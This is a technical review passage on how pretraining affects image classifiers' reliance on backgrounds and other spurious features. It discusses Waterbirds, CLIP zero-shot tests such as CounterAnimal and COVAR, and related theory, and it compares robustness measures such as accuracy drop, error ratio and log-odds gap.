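| Clarity $a/\sigma$ | Accuracy from the core feature alone | Best classifier, average | Best classifier, minority images |
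|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.1% | 96.0% | 31.8% |
| 2 | 97.7% | 99.2% | 89.7% |
| 3 | 99.9% | almost 100% | 99.4% |

A clearer representation of the bird can raise the minority scores in this table, but more training can't. Pretraining could increase the size of the core feature relative to the background, so that the model uses the bird earlier in training. It could also reduce noise in the core feature, so that the model relies less on the background even at the end of training. Rescaling the features, as whitening does, changes only their sizes, so it can't reduce this noise.

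### Which of two predictive features do networks learn?

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) tested what happens when two features predict the label equally well. They generated 100,000 images, each showing one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. They then fitted linear classifiers to the upper layers of an untrained ResNet-50 and an untrained AlexNet (an older convolutional design). In both networks, colour was the easiest to decode, followed by shape and then texture.

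They then trained the networks on 4,900 images in which two of the features always indicated the same label. The networks favoured colour over shape and shape over texture, the same order as how easily the features could be decoded before training. In two AlexNet layers, shape became harder to decode than in the untrained network, even though it predicted every label. Two pairs of features are a small sample, but the result fits the idea that the initial representation determines which feature the network favours.

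Hermann and Lampinen also tested how ease and reliability affect which feature a network favors. Each input was a list of 32 zeros and ones. One half of the list contained an easy feature, which a single linear layer can compute. The other half contained a harder feature, which requires a nonlinear calculation and predicted the label 90% of the time. They varied the easy feature's reliability between 50% and 100% and trained a small five-layer network on 256 examples. The network already favored the easy feature when it was right only 80% of the time.

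These networks started from random weights, so the experiments don't test pretraining directly. But Hermann and Lampinen also trained networks to classify one feature while the others varied independently. The feature that determined the label generally became easier to decode, while the others became harder to decode but didn't disappear. A network pretrained to recognise shapes should therefore start its next task with shape easier to decode and colour harder. Hermann and Lampinen warn that pretraining may also suppress features that a later task needs.

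The order they found is not universal. They cite earlier work in which ImageNet networks preferred texture to shape, the reverse of their result. Their textures were fine patterns, recognisable within 10 × 10 pixels, and the dataset's design probably affected how available each feature was.

### Availability against predictivity

*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) varied a feature's availability separately from its predictivity, which is how often the feature alone gives the right label. The synthetic data contained a core feature with a predictivity of 0.9 and a spurious feature that was no more predictive. Multiplying the spurious feature by a larger number made it more available, much like increasing $b$ in the worked example.

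They trained networks on 3,200 examples and tested them on 900 combinations of the two features, evenly spaced over the possible values. A classifier that follows the data optimally should use the spurious feature to some extent, so they measured reliance beyond that level. Their score, which they call shortcut bias, is

$$\text{bias}=\text{reliance}_{\text{network}}-\text{reliance}_{\text{optimal}}.$$

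The bias ranges from −1 to 1. An eight-layer network had a positive bias when the spurious feature was more available, and when this advantage was large enough, the network relied more on the spurious feature than on the more predictive one. Adding layers increased the bias in tests where the spurious feature was 64 times as large and had a predictivity of 0.85.

The effect also appeared in simple images containing a coloured circle and a coloured square. The circle's colour was the spurious feature, and the circle's area determined how available that feature was. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch relied too much on the circle when the circle covered four times the area of the square, even when the square predicted the label better. The background of a photograph usually covers more of the image than the object does, so area alone could make the background more available.

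For a two-layer network with a common nonlinear activation (ReLU, which sets negative values to zero), Hermann and colleagues derive a rule for which feature has more influence. The core feature wins if

$$a_{\text{core}}^2\,\mu_{\text{core}}^2>a_{\text{spu}}^2\,\mu_{\text{spu}}^2,$$

where $a$ is availability and $\mu$ is a number that grows with predictivity. For predictivities of 0.9 and 0.85, $\mu$ is about 1.28 and 1.04, so the spurious feature wins once it is about 1.24 times as available. As in the worked example, availability enters squared and can outweigh a difference in predictivity. The derivation assumes a very wide network and tightly clustered data, and it gives the direction of the bias but no practical estimate of its size.

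The same analysis finds no availability bias in linear networks, which seems to contradict the worked example. They differ mainly because the example describes the first training step, whereas Hermann and colleagues study trained networks. Making a feature larger changes how quickly a linear classifier learns it, but not the solution it reaches given enough data and training. Their experiments agree, because linear networks were relatively unbiased after training. Their proof is weaker support, because in its simplified setting the linear network can learn only one pattern of weights. That pattern favours the more available feature, as the example's first step does, but their sensitivity measure is zero for any single pattern because it ignores the overall size of the output.

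Hermann and colleagues also trained ResNet-18 on versions of Waterbirds in which the bird had a predictivity of 0.99. As they made the background more predictive, accuracy on birds on the wrong background fell far more than it would have for an optimal classifier. They then kept the correlation fixed and made the background less available by enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background or converting it to greyscale. Each change raised accuracy on these birds.

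Hermann and colleagues repeated the background changes with a frozen ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, training only its final layer. The changes still affected accuracy, so the pretrained classifier still relied on the background to some extent. They nevertheless conclude that pretraining helped, perhaps because it had made the network less sensitive to some background changes. The comparison with the ResNet-18 can't isolate the effect of pretraining, because the ResNet-18 was smaller and learned all its weights from the biased images.

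### Extractability after pretraining

The clearest test of this idea in pretrained networks comes from language models. Researchers had found that these models represent a sentence's grammar and meaning in detail, yet often rely on superficial cues after fine-tuning. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha et al., 2021) proposes that two quantities predict which feature a model will use. One is extractability, or how easily the feature can be decoded from the pretrained representation. The other is the evidence against the spurious feature in the fine-tuning data.

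In tests of BERT, RoBERTa, T5 and GPT-2, the more extractable the target feature was relative to the spurious one, the less evidence the models needed before they used it. A model can therefore represent a feature and still rely on another that is easier to extract. Similarly, the frozen CLIP features described birds well, but the biased classifier relied on the background.

*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the test to GPT-2 trained with rewards instead of correct answers. Evidence here means the proportion of training examples that contain the spurious feature without the target feature. When the target feature was harder to extract, GPT-2 needed more of this evidence to earn a high reward on new examples. The nearest equivalent in Waterbirds is the 5% of training birds on the wrong background.

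In Kirichenko and colleagues' reversed Waterbirds task, bird and scene interfered with each other about equally, which gives a rough idea of their relative extractability. If the two features are about equally available in their pretrained ResNet-50, $a/b$ is close to the switching point, and representing birds moderately better could have a large effect on worst-group accuracy.

Availability in the frozen features may be a weaker guide to full fine-tuning, which changes the features. The forum post *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* compares linear probes with fine-tuned classifiers on text. It defines feature strength as a score for how readily a classifier adopts a feature when several features predict the label. For probes, strength was highly correlated with the difference between the average activations of the two classes, which corresponds to $a$ and $b$ in the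 worked example. The correlation was much lower for fine-tuned classifiers, and a feature's strength under probing was only weakly related to its strength under fine-tuning. The worked example is therefore a better guide to probes than to fine-tuned classifiers.

### Theory from 2025 and 2026

Recent theory gives conditions much like the one in the worked example. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves, for a simplified network, that the spurious feature is learned faster at the start of training if

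$$\beta^{s}(2\alpha-1)>\beta^{c}.$$

This condition is the same as $0.9\,b^2>a^2$ if $\alpha$ is the share of images in which the spurious feature matches the label, and $\beta^s$ and $\beta^c$ are the squared sizes of the spurious and core features. For linear regression, *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) connects reliance on a spurious feature to that feature's simplicity and its correlation with the core feature. It measures simplicity by the spurious feature's largest variance in any direction, which again corresponds to $b^2$.

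*To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training algorithm, with Muon, a newer one that learns features at more similar speeds. In an experiment with handwritten digits and one spurious pixel, SGD did better when the pixel was faint, because its simplicity bias favoured the digit. When the pixel was bright enough, the same bias favoured the pixel and Muon did better. Simplicity bias can therefore protect against a spurious feature if the core feature is more available, and pretraining would have to make it so.

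None of these three results concerns pretraining directly. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) makes a connection through description length, the number of bits needed to specify a rule plus the bits needed to correct its errors. A learner that minimises the total prefers the simple rule on small datasets and the more accurate one on large datasets. It changes from a spurious rule to a core rule once the number of images $N$ exceeds

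$$N^*=\frac{L_{\text{core}}-L_{\text{spu}}}{h_{\text{spu}}-h_{\text{core}}},$$

where $L$ is the length of each rule in bits and $h$ is the average number of bits needed per image to correct it. As an invented example, a background rule that is right 95% of the time costs about 0.286 bits per image, and a perfect bird rule costs none. If the bird rule takes 1,000 more bits to describe, the learner needs about 3,500 images before it prefers that rule. If pretraining has already supplied most of the description and only 100 extra bits remain, about 350 images are enough.

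*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* reports experiments in which networks switched features at dataset sizes close to those its theory predicted. The idea that pretraining shortens the core rule appears only in the discussion, as a possible explanation. Whether it holds also depends on the pretraining data, because pretraining could just as well shorten the description of the background.

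Two other papers analyse fine-tuning in diagonal linear networks, simple models that multiply two weights for each input. Anguita (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, identifies four regimes that differ in how well a network can reuse old features and refine them. Smaller initial weights in the earlier layers allow both, which helps when the new task needs only some of the features learned in pretraining. *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) studies tasks with few relevant inputs, some of which pretraining has already identified, so fine-tuning has fewer left to find. Both papers support the idea that pretraining changes which solutions fine-tuning tends to reach, but neither establishes that it shifts reliance from the background to the object when both predict the label.

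### Can pretraining correct a bias in the task data?

In *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Mądry (2024) argue that pretraining helps a model extrapolate to unfamiliar kinds of images but generally does not correct biases in the fine-tuning data. They distinguish two ways that test images can differ from training images. In an in-support shift, the test images could all have occurred in training, but in different proportions, such as when cats are photographed mostly indoors in training and mostly outdoors in the test. In an out-of-support shift, the test contains something new, such as photographs taken at night when all the training photographs were taken by day.

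Their argument begins with a theorem about logistic regression. Let $W$ be the space spanned by the training inputs. If the loss has a minimum, gradient descent with a suitable learning rate reaches

$$\hat w=w^*_{\text{ref}}+\text{proj}_{W^{\perp}}\,w_{\text{init}}.$$

The first term depends only on the training data. Training never changes the second term, which is the part of the initial weights outside $W$. If pretraining affects only the initial weights, it can affect predictions about night-time photographs but not about new mixtures of familiar cats and rooms.

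In the worked example, too, the classifier reaches the same final direction from any starting weights, because bird and background both vary in the training images. But the theorem applies only to fixed input features, and the mechanism proposed here is that pretraining changes them. With a linear probe, the pretrained network supplies the features, so a clearer representation of the bird changes $w^*_{\text{ref}}$. The theorem also excludes data that a linear classifier can separate perfectly, because the logistic loss then has no minimum. It therefore doesn't cover the features of networks that classify every training image correctly.

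Cohen-Wang and colleagues' experiments therefore challenge the mechanism more seriously than the theorem does. The team altered ImageNet in four ways and fine-tuned two pretrained transformers of the same design, one of them a CLIP model. In the test closest to Waterbirds, they tinted half of the training images with a colour specific to their class, and the other half and all test images with random colours. In another in-support test, they changed how common the classes were. One out-of-support test used unfamiliar tints, and the other used upside-down images.

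They measured effective robustness, using a network trained from scratch to set the expected accuracy. The pretrained models had substantial effective robustness on the out-of-support tests and almost none on the in-support tests. Training a linear probe before fine-tuning, or starting from CLIP's zero-shot classifier, did not change these results.

These results are compatible with large gains on Waterbirds, partly because the studies used different measures. Effective robustness excludes the gain that better accuracy on ordinary images would predict, while the worst-group accuracy that Ghosal and colleagues measured includes it.

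The strength of the correlation also differs. Cohen-Wang and colleagues varied the proportion of images with a class-specific tint and found an exception to their rule at 90%, where pretraining increased effective robustness. They suggest that randomly tinted images had become so rare that the test resembled an out-of-support shift, and that the pretrained models generalised better from the few examples available. This explanation should apply even more strongly to Waterbirds, which has 56 waterbirds on land, than to ImageNet, which still has about 130 randomly tinted images per class at 90%. It also fits Ghosal and colleagues' finding that pretrained networks needed some exceptions to the correlation in the training data and made better use of them.

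A third reason is that the tint changes every pixel. Even when a model represents the object well, the object may be no easier to learn than a feature that covers the whole image. The experiment also compared only two pretrained models with networks trained from scratch, so it can't show whether more pretraining would have changed the order.

The starting weights mattered when fine-tuning was short or used a low learning rate. With these settings, a model that started from CLIP's zero-shot classifier kept substantial effective robustness in the tint test. But the settings generally lowered its accuracy on both ordinary and shifted images, so Cohen-Wang and colleagues consider them impractical. The result is still evidence that the theorem's account of converged training does not apply to every fine-tuned model.

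Their broader comparison of 55 pretrained models is less relevant. The highest effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, a newly collected test set, was 1.80 points, even though one model had a billion parameters and was pretrained on two billion captioned images. But ImageNet-V2 closely resembles ImageNet and doesn't deliberately break any spurious correlation, so results on it can't show whether these models relied less on backgrounds.

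The CelebA results support their position more strongly. A CLIP model fine-tuned on the full dataset had very little effective robustness. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the same pretrained model on just 64 images, all of women. Half were copies of the other half with only the hair colour changed, so that age, hairstyle and other attributes no longer predicted the label. This model had high accuracy and high effective robustness, and generalised to men better than networks trained from scratch on the same kind of data.

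The worked example also explains this result. When the spurious feature matches the label only half the time, it contributes nothing to the first gradient step, and the core feature determines the prediction even if it is less available. Pretraining and unbiased data can then each reduce reliance on the spurious feature. On satellite images, Cohen-Wang and colleagues combined pretraining with a form of last-layer retraining and got higher effective robustness than from either alone. The two methods mostly corrected errors on different images.

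### When should more pretraining favour the core feature?

For a spurious feature that matches the label with probability $p$, the minority margin in the worked example is proportional to $a^2-(2p-1)\,b^2$. The core feature wins at the first step if

$$\frac{a}{b}>\sqrt{2p-1}.$$

The threshold is 0.71 for a 75% correlation, 0.95 for 95% and 1 for 100%. More pretraining should therefore help if it makes the object more available relative to the background. This is most likely when the network must learn to distinguish similar objects in varied surroundings, for example by classifying many species of bird. If extra data improve the representations of bird and background by the same factor, $a/b$ and the order don't change. Giving the cues separate labels can also help, as the bird feeder class in ImageNet-21k probably did.

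The task data must also contain exceptions, meaning images whose background doesn't match the label. If the correlation is 100%, relying on the background never increases the loss, so the example's classifier keeps its weights in the same proportions as after the first step, however long it trains. The core feature then outweighs the background only if $a>b$. If the data contain a few exceptions, the outcome depends on whether the pretrained features let the classifier learn something general from those images, and on whether fine-tuning preserves those features.

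High accuracy on balanced data does not guarantee any of this, because it measures how clearly a network represents the bird, not how available the background is to a classifier. That could be why CLIP and DINOv2 features gave almost the same worst-group accuracy with classifiers trained on balanced data but very different results with classifiers trained on biased data. If so, shrinking the background's contribution to the CLIP features, without changing how they represent the bird, should close much of the gap between the two classifiers trained on biased data.

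## Do CLIP models use backgrounds when they are given no task data?

When CLIP classifies images zero-shot, any reliance on backgrounds must come from its pretraining, and several studies have found such reliance. CLIP is less affected than ImageNet-trained networks by ImageNet's spurious features, but researchers have reversed that ranking by choosing the test photographs differently. Larger CLIP models rely less on backgrounds by some measures but not others.

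### Spurious features from ImageNet

*Spuriosity Rankings* (Wang, Moayeri and colleagues, 2022) provides the most favourable evidence for CLIP. It sorts ImageNet photographs by how strongly each one shows the usual spurious features of its class, so an otter in rippling water ranks higher than an otter on dry land.

To find these features, they examined an adversarially trained ResNet-50, a network that learns from images altered to fool it. Its neurons are easier to interpret than those of an ordinary network. Annotators looked at the five most important neurons for each of the 1,000 classes and marked 630 of the 5,000 pairs of class and neuron as spurious. These pairs cover 357 classes. The spuriosity of an image $x$ in class $c$ is

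$$\text{spuriosity}(x)=\frac{1}{|S_c|}\sum_{i\in S_c}\frac{r_i(x)-\mu_{ic}}{\sigma_{ic}},$$

where $S_c$ is the set of spurious neurons for the class, $r_i(x)$ is how strongly neuron $i$ responds to the image, and $\mu_{ic}$ and $\sigma_{ic}$ are the mean and standard deviation of that response within the class. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues then compared accuracy on the ten highest-ranked and the ten lowest-ranked validation images of each class.

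All 89 models in the comparison scored 10 to 30 points lower on the low-ranked images than on the high-ranked ones. Zero-shot CLIP models did much better on the low-ranked images than their accuracy on the high-ranked images predicted, so they had high effective robustness. The paper's introduction lists CLIP as the most biased kind of model, but this contradicts its results and appears to be a mistake.

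CLIP's effective robustness fell considerably when Wang, Moayeri and colleagues used a linear classifier fitted to ImageNet, instead of one built from text descriptions, on top of the frozen image features. The features were the same, so the loss must come from the classifier's weights. A classifier trained on thousands of photographs of otters in water may learn to give water some weight, whereas the text description "otter" doesn't depend on ImageNet's photographs.

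*From What to How* (2025) supports this with the spurious AUC, which Neuhaus and colleagues used to test whether a classifier ranks real objects above pictures of the cue alone. Zero-shot CLIP models were more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers, and larger CLIP models did better than smaller ones. A classifier built from text avoids some errors that come from training images, but language introduces others. CLIP did much worse when a class name was ambiguous, such as "crane", or when the image contained written words.

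The test in *Spuriosity Rankings* probably understates CLIP's reliance on spurious features. An ImageNet-trained network selected the features, so the test can't include any that only CLIP has learned. Adversarially trained ResNets, the family that includes the selecting network, had the lowest effective robustness of all. CLIP also seems to have different weaknesses from the other models. The drops across the 357 classes had an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models, but zero-shot CLIP's drops correlated least with those of the others.

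Averaging the accuracy drop over classes can also hide reliance on spurious features, because such a feature sometimes lowers accuracy instead of raising it, and these cases cancel out some of the drops in other classes. In 15.7% of the classes, models did worse when the usual cue was present. For example, photographs of car wheels often show the rest of the car, and models then tend to name the car. Accuracy on these photographs was 54.2 points lower than on photographs of car wheels without the cue.

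Results are less favourable when tests compare groups. Zhang and Ré (2022), in *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness*, measured zero-shot robustness gaps of up to 80.7 points across nine benchmarks for CLIP and similar models, compared with the 32.6-point gap that Setlur and colleagues found for CLIP on Waterbirds. Such a large gap shows that zero-shot classification can fail badly for some groups, but the cause need not be a spurious feature.

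### CounterAnimal

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built a test from CLIP's errors. They downloaded 300 to 800 recent iNaturalist photographs of each of many animals that are also ImageNet classes. They removed by hand photographs that had wrong labels, damaged pixels or several kinds of object, and those in which the animal was largely hidden or didn't fill most of the frame. They then sorted the rest into 14 backgrounds, such as snow, grass, sky or a human hand.

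Wang, Lin and colleagues used one CLIP model, a ViT-B/32 pretrained on LAION-400M, to select photographs for their dataset, CounterAnimal. The model classified each photograph as one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, with each class name preceded by "A photo of". The researchers kept an animal if the model's accuracy on it differed by more than 5% between backgrounds. Photographs with the highest-accuracy background became the animal's easy group, and those with the lowest-accuracy background became its hard group. CounterAnimal contains 45 animals, with 7,174 easy photographs and 5,926 hard ones.

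The selecting model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% of those on grass. Its accuracy fell from 87.8% for vultures in the sky to 41.8% for vultures in trees, and from 56.9% for dung beetles on earth to 17.0% for those on a person's hand. Averaged over the 45 animals, it scored 67.1% on the easy groups and 37.0% on the hard ones, a drop of 30.2 points.

Other models showed smaller drops. The table covers networks that differ in size, pretraining data, or whether they learned from captions or ImageNet labels. DFN-2B is a web dataset that a network filtered to remove poor examples.

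| Network | Pretraining data | Easy | Hard | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 73.1% | 52.2% | 20.9 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | LAION-2B | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | DFN-2B, filtered | 85.0% | 70.6% | 14.4 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 80.9% | 63.3% | 17.6 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DFN-2B, filtered | 90.8% | 80.6% | 10.2 |
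| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 |

Pretraining on LAION-2B instead of LAION-400M, which is about a fifth the size, reduced the drop by only one or two points. Larger models and filtered data reduced it more. Wang, Lin and colleagues suggest that a larger dataset can contain the same correlations as a smaller one, in which case more data would not remove them. They also prove, in a simplified model, that training on captions can lead CLIP to match backgrounds with object names.

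Every CLIP design tested did worse in the hard group. A ViT-B/32 pretrained on LAION-2B did worse for all 45 animals, and OpenAI's ViT-B/32 did worse for 43 of them. OpenAI trained its model on its own collection of web images, so the pattern isn't confined to models trained on LAION.

Wang, Lin and colleagues emphasise that networks trained on ImageNet had smaller drops than CLIP models, but the best ImageNet networks were also more accurate on the easy photographs than most of the CLIP models. When easy accuracy is similar, the difference is smaller. The filtered CLIP ViT-B/16 and the ImageNet ViT-B/16 both recognised 85.0% of the easy photographs, and the CLIP model was 4.4 points behind on the hard ones. OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16 scored 73.1% on the easy photographs and 56.6% on the hard ones, almost the same as VGG-11, an older ImageNet network, which scored 73.4% and 56.1%. ImageNet networks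 also have an advantage on this task because they learned the 1,000 classes from labelled examples, whereas CLIP is given only the class names.

### Does a smaller drop mean less reliance?

The drop in accuracy is a poor way to compare background reliance between models of different quality. Wang, Lin and colleagues also tested a ViT-B/32 pretrained on only 1.4 million images. It got almost every photograph wrong in both groups, so its drop was 0.01 points. Two multimodal language models, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-1.5, had drops of 8.3 and 10.0 points, but they recognised only 48% and 40% of the easy photographs, even when choosing among 20 names.

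At the other end of the scale, a model close to 100% accuracy has few errors left in either group, so its drop must be small. This matters for the claim that larger CLIP models are more robust. Two other measures allow for it. One is the error ratio, the error rate on the hard photographs divided by the error rate on the easy ones. The other is the gap in log-odds:

$$\Delta=\log\frac{a_{\text{easy}}}{1-a_{\text{easy}}}-\log\frac{a_{\text{hard}}}{1-a_{\text{hard}}},$$

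where $a$ is accuracy as a fraction. The table applies both measures to the five CLIP models pretrained on LAION-2B with patches of 16 or 14 pixels, ordered by size.

| Network | Easy | Hard | Drop (points) | Error ratio | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 73.18% | 53.18% | 20.0 | 1.75 | 0.88 |
| ViT-L/14 | 82.23% | 66.27% | 16.0 | 1.90 | 0.86 |
| ViT-H/14 | 85.74% | 73.13% | 12.6 | 1.88 | 0.79 |
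| ViT-G/14 | 86.81% | 73.32% | 13.5 | 2.02 | 0.87 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 87.57% | 76.96% | 10.6 | 1.85 | 0.75 |

The accuracy drop almost halves from the smallest model to the largest. The log-odds gap falls by only about 15%, and not steadily, since ViT-G/14 is nearly back at the smallest model's value. The error ratio rises from 1.75 to 1.85 because larger models eliminate a greater share of their errors on easy photographs than on hard ones.

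The drop is smaller mostly because ViT-bigG/14 is more accurate in general. If it had the same log-odds gap as ViT-B/16, its easy accuracy of 87.57% would imply a hard accuracy of about 74.6%, a drop of 13.0 points. Higher accuracy alone would therefore account for about 7.0 of the 9.4 points by which the drop shrank.

Even the remaining part depends on the wording of the prompt. Wang, Lin and colleagues repeated the test with the average of 80 prompts for each class. The drop was then 15.9 points for ViT-B/16 and 10.8 for ViT-H/14, but the log-odds gaps were nearly equal, at 0.72 and 0.71.

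The log-odds gap matches the idea of reliance used in earlier sections more closely than the drop does. If the background adds a fixed amount to a score, as Kirichenko and colleagues found was roughly true for Waterbirds, a clearer view of the animal reduces errors without reducing the background's contribution. But the gap is a rough measure, because it uses averages over 45 animals whose accuracies differ widely. Users may care more about errors than about reliance, and for them the rise in hard accuracy from 53% to 77% is an improvement whatever its cause.

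Wang, Lin and colleagues also measured effective robustness and concluded, as they did from the drop, that larger models and filtered data help more than additional data. But in their published accuracies, effective robustness depends heavily on the reference line. A straight line fitted to all 15 of their ImageNet networks predicts a hard accuracy of 56.0% for the LAION-2B ViT-B/16 and 77.4% for ViT-bigG/14. The models' effective robustness is then −2.8 and −0.4 points, so the larger model does better by 2.4 points. Without AlexNet, by far the least accurate of the 15, the line is steeper and the values are −0.8 and −1.5. The larger model then looks slightly worse, so this comparison is weak evidence that either model is more robust.

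Filtering the training data has the same problem. At ViT-L/14 size, replacing LAION-2B with the filtered dataset DFN-2B lowers the drop from 16.0 to 10.2 points, but the log-odds gap is 0.86 with both. The gap is 0.74 with DataComp-1B, another filtered dataset, which is some evidence that filtering has a benefit beyond better accuracy.

### Selection by CLIP's own errors

A dataset selected from one model's errors will tend to make that model look worse than others. Each group in CounterAnimal contains about 130 to 160 photographs on average, so some differences between backgrounds are due to chance. Choosing the best and worst background for each animal favours differences that chance has enlarged. This could explain why the model used for selection dropped 30.2 points, while three ViT-B/32 models pretrained on other data dropped 22.2 to 24.2. With the 80 prompts, the first model's drop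 fell to 23.5 points, and Wang, Lin and colleagues conclude that the selection mainly overfitted the prompt.

Selection also affects the comparison with ImageNet networks, as it did in the test by Neuhaus and colleagues. If CLIP and an ImageNet network relied equally on backgrounds, but for different animals, choosing animals that CLIP fails on would make CLIP look worse.

Wang, Lin and colleagues tested this by repeating the selection with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. They call the new dataset CounterAnimal-I.

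| Network | Drop on CounterAnimal | Drop on CounterAnimal-I |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 15.4 | 27.7 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 10.0 | 18.4 |
| ConvNeXt-L, ImageNet | 7.7 | 12.7 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 16.5 | 17.1 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, DFN-2B | 14.4 | 14.6 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 16.0 | 15.8 |

On CounterAnimal-I, the ranking of the two ViT-B/16 families reverses. The filtered CLIP model also beats the ImageNet ViT-B/16 on the hard photographs, 68.8% to 66.6%, although it does slightly worse on the easy ones. Neither dataset can therefore show which kind of training leads to more reliance on backgrounds overall. The two kinds of network probably have partly different spurious features, so a test based on one family's errors would underestimate the other family's reliance. This applies to both *Spuriosity Rankings* and CounterAnimal.

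CLIP's drops in the table barely changed, which is harder to explain by selection alone. If its problems were entirely specific to CounterAnimal, the drops should have been much smaller on photographs chosen by a ResNet-50. Some backgrounds may mislead both families of models, or some photographs may be difficult for reasons unrelated to the background.

### Other reasons why the hard photographs may be hard

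Unlike Waterbirds, CounterAnimal doesn't show the same animals on different backgrounds, so the photographs in its two groups can also differ in pose, distance, lighting and much else. Flamingos, for example, are easy in water and hard against the sky, where they are probably flying. The sky is also the hard background for bramblings, black storks and pelicans. A model that ignores the background could still fail to recognise a flying pelican because it has learned the shape of a sitting one.

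One way to test this is to remove the background. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) used a segmentation model to outline each object in an image, then classified each object with the rest of the image masked. Accuracy rose to nearly 100% on Waterbirds and up to 100% on UrbanCars. These scores are optimistic where the method used the true label to choose among the masked objects, but they suggest that the surroundings cause many of the errors on both datasets.

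On CounterAnimal, the difference between easy and hard photographs remained above 5 points after the backgrounds were masked. For two of the models it hardly changed, staying at about 10 and 6 points. Background pixels can't directly cause a difference that remains when they are gone, so for those two models, at least, pose, lighting or some other property of the animal's appearance must explain most of the drop. An imperfect mask could leave traces of the background, but probably not enough to preserve nearly the whole difference.

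Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, went further and tried to identify the cause of each error. They divided an image into regions with similar features, stopped the CLIP network from attending to one region at a time, and measured how much the image's similarity to the predicted class name fell:

$$\Delta s_k=\cos(z,t)-\cos(z_k,t).$$

Here $z$ is the image's position in the embedding space, $z_k$ is its position when the network can't attend to region $k$, and $t$ is the text's position. They then used automatically generated outlines of the objects to check whether the important regions were mainly on the object or the background.

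CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones in this test. Agarwal and colleagues attributed 6.23% of the errors on the easy photographs and 7.26% of those on the hard ones to the background. These errors occurred on about 2.0% of the easy photographs and 3.4% of the hard ones, so the background would account for only 1.4 of the 14.5 points between the two error rates. Across the whole dataset, 60.4% of errors were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar and a cheetah, with similarity judged by the language model GPT-4o.

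That is a serious objection to treating the CounterAnimal drop as a measure of background reliance, but the method probably undercounts background errors. It identifies regions that support the wrong answer, but the background may instead have weakened the right one. For example, suppose a polar bear's shape adds 5 to the score for "polar bear" and 4.5 to the score for "brown bear". Snow adds 1 to the "polar bear" score, grass subtracts 1 from it, and neither affects the "brown bear" score.

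| Background | Score for "polar bear" | Score for "brown bear" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 6 | 4.5 | polar bear |
| Grass | 4 | 4.5 | brown bear |

Only the background has changed, so the background caused the error on grass. But the whole score for "brown bear" comes from the animal, and the method would classify the error as a confusion between similar animals. When animals are similar, a small contribution from the background can decide the answer. The shares that Agarwal and colleagues report are therefore better evidence that animals are hard to tell apart than that backgrounds matter little.

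### Changing the background while keeping the object

The strongest evidence that zero-shot CLIP uses backgrounds comes from images in which researchers changed the scene but kept the object. On one such dataset, Waterbirds, *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports that OpenAI's CLIP recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water and 70.1% on land, a gap that differences in pose can't explain.

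Agarwal and colleagues created a larger set of this kind, called COVAR, with both animals and manufactured objects. They took 50 ImageNet photographs from each of 33 classes and used an image-editing model to place each object in 20 scenes, including a desert, a living room and a railway track, producing 33,000 images. CLIP ViT-B/16 was on average 23.8 points less accurate on these images than on the original photographs. Accuracy hardly changed for three classes and fell by more than 50 points for three others.

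The edited images may exaggerate the effect. An editing model can alter the object slightly or leave visible traces, and Agarwal and colleagues did not report a control that swapped one ordinary background for another of the same kind. Some of the combinations of object and background are also stranger than anything in CounterAnimal.

Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the small shares in the paper's error analysis. CLIP ViT-B/16 misclassified 47.8% of the edited images, and the analysis attributed 15.6% of these errors to the background, or about 7.5 errors per 100 images. But the edits had added almost 24 errors per 100 images. Either the editing often damaged the objects, or the analysis put most of the errors caused by new backgrounds into other categories, as with the polar bear.

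CLIP's wrong answers show some effect of the background. When an object was on railway tracks, CLIP often misidentified it as a "locomotive" or "bullet train". The effect seems stronger when the object is small. When Agarwal and colleagues made the object take up less of the image, CLIP ViT-B/16's accuracy fell from 52.2% to 25.0%, and the share of errors attributed to the background rose from 15.6% to 33.9%. Changing the viewpoint reduced accuracy almost as much, to 26.1%, but the share of errors attributed to the background rose only to 16.8%. CounterAnimal excludes photographs in which the animal is small, so it may understate how much CLIP relies on backgrounds.

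There is also some evidence that these associations come from the web data. Wang, Lin and colleagues searched LAION-5B, a larger LAION collection, for the 100 images closest to each animal's name and counted how many had each background. The easy background was more common than the hard one for 36 of the 44 animals in their table. For polar bears, they counted 17 images with snow and one with grass.

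Frequency doesn't explain every case. For water snakes, the search found 34 images on water and 29 on the ground, yet the selecting model's accuracy fell from 68.9% on water to 1.2% on the ground. The word "water" in the name may contribute, since it could also match the scene, as in "waterbird". But the name can't be the whole explanation either, because the same model recognised sea lions more often on sand than in water.

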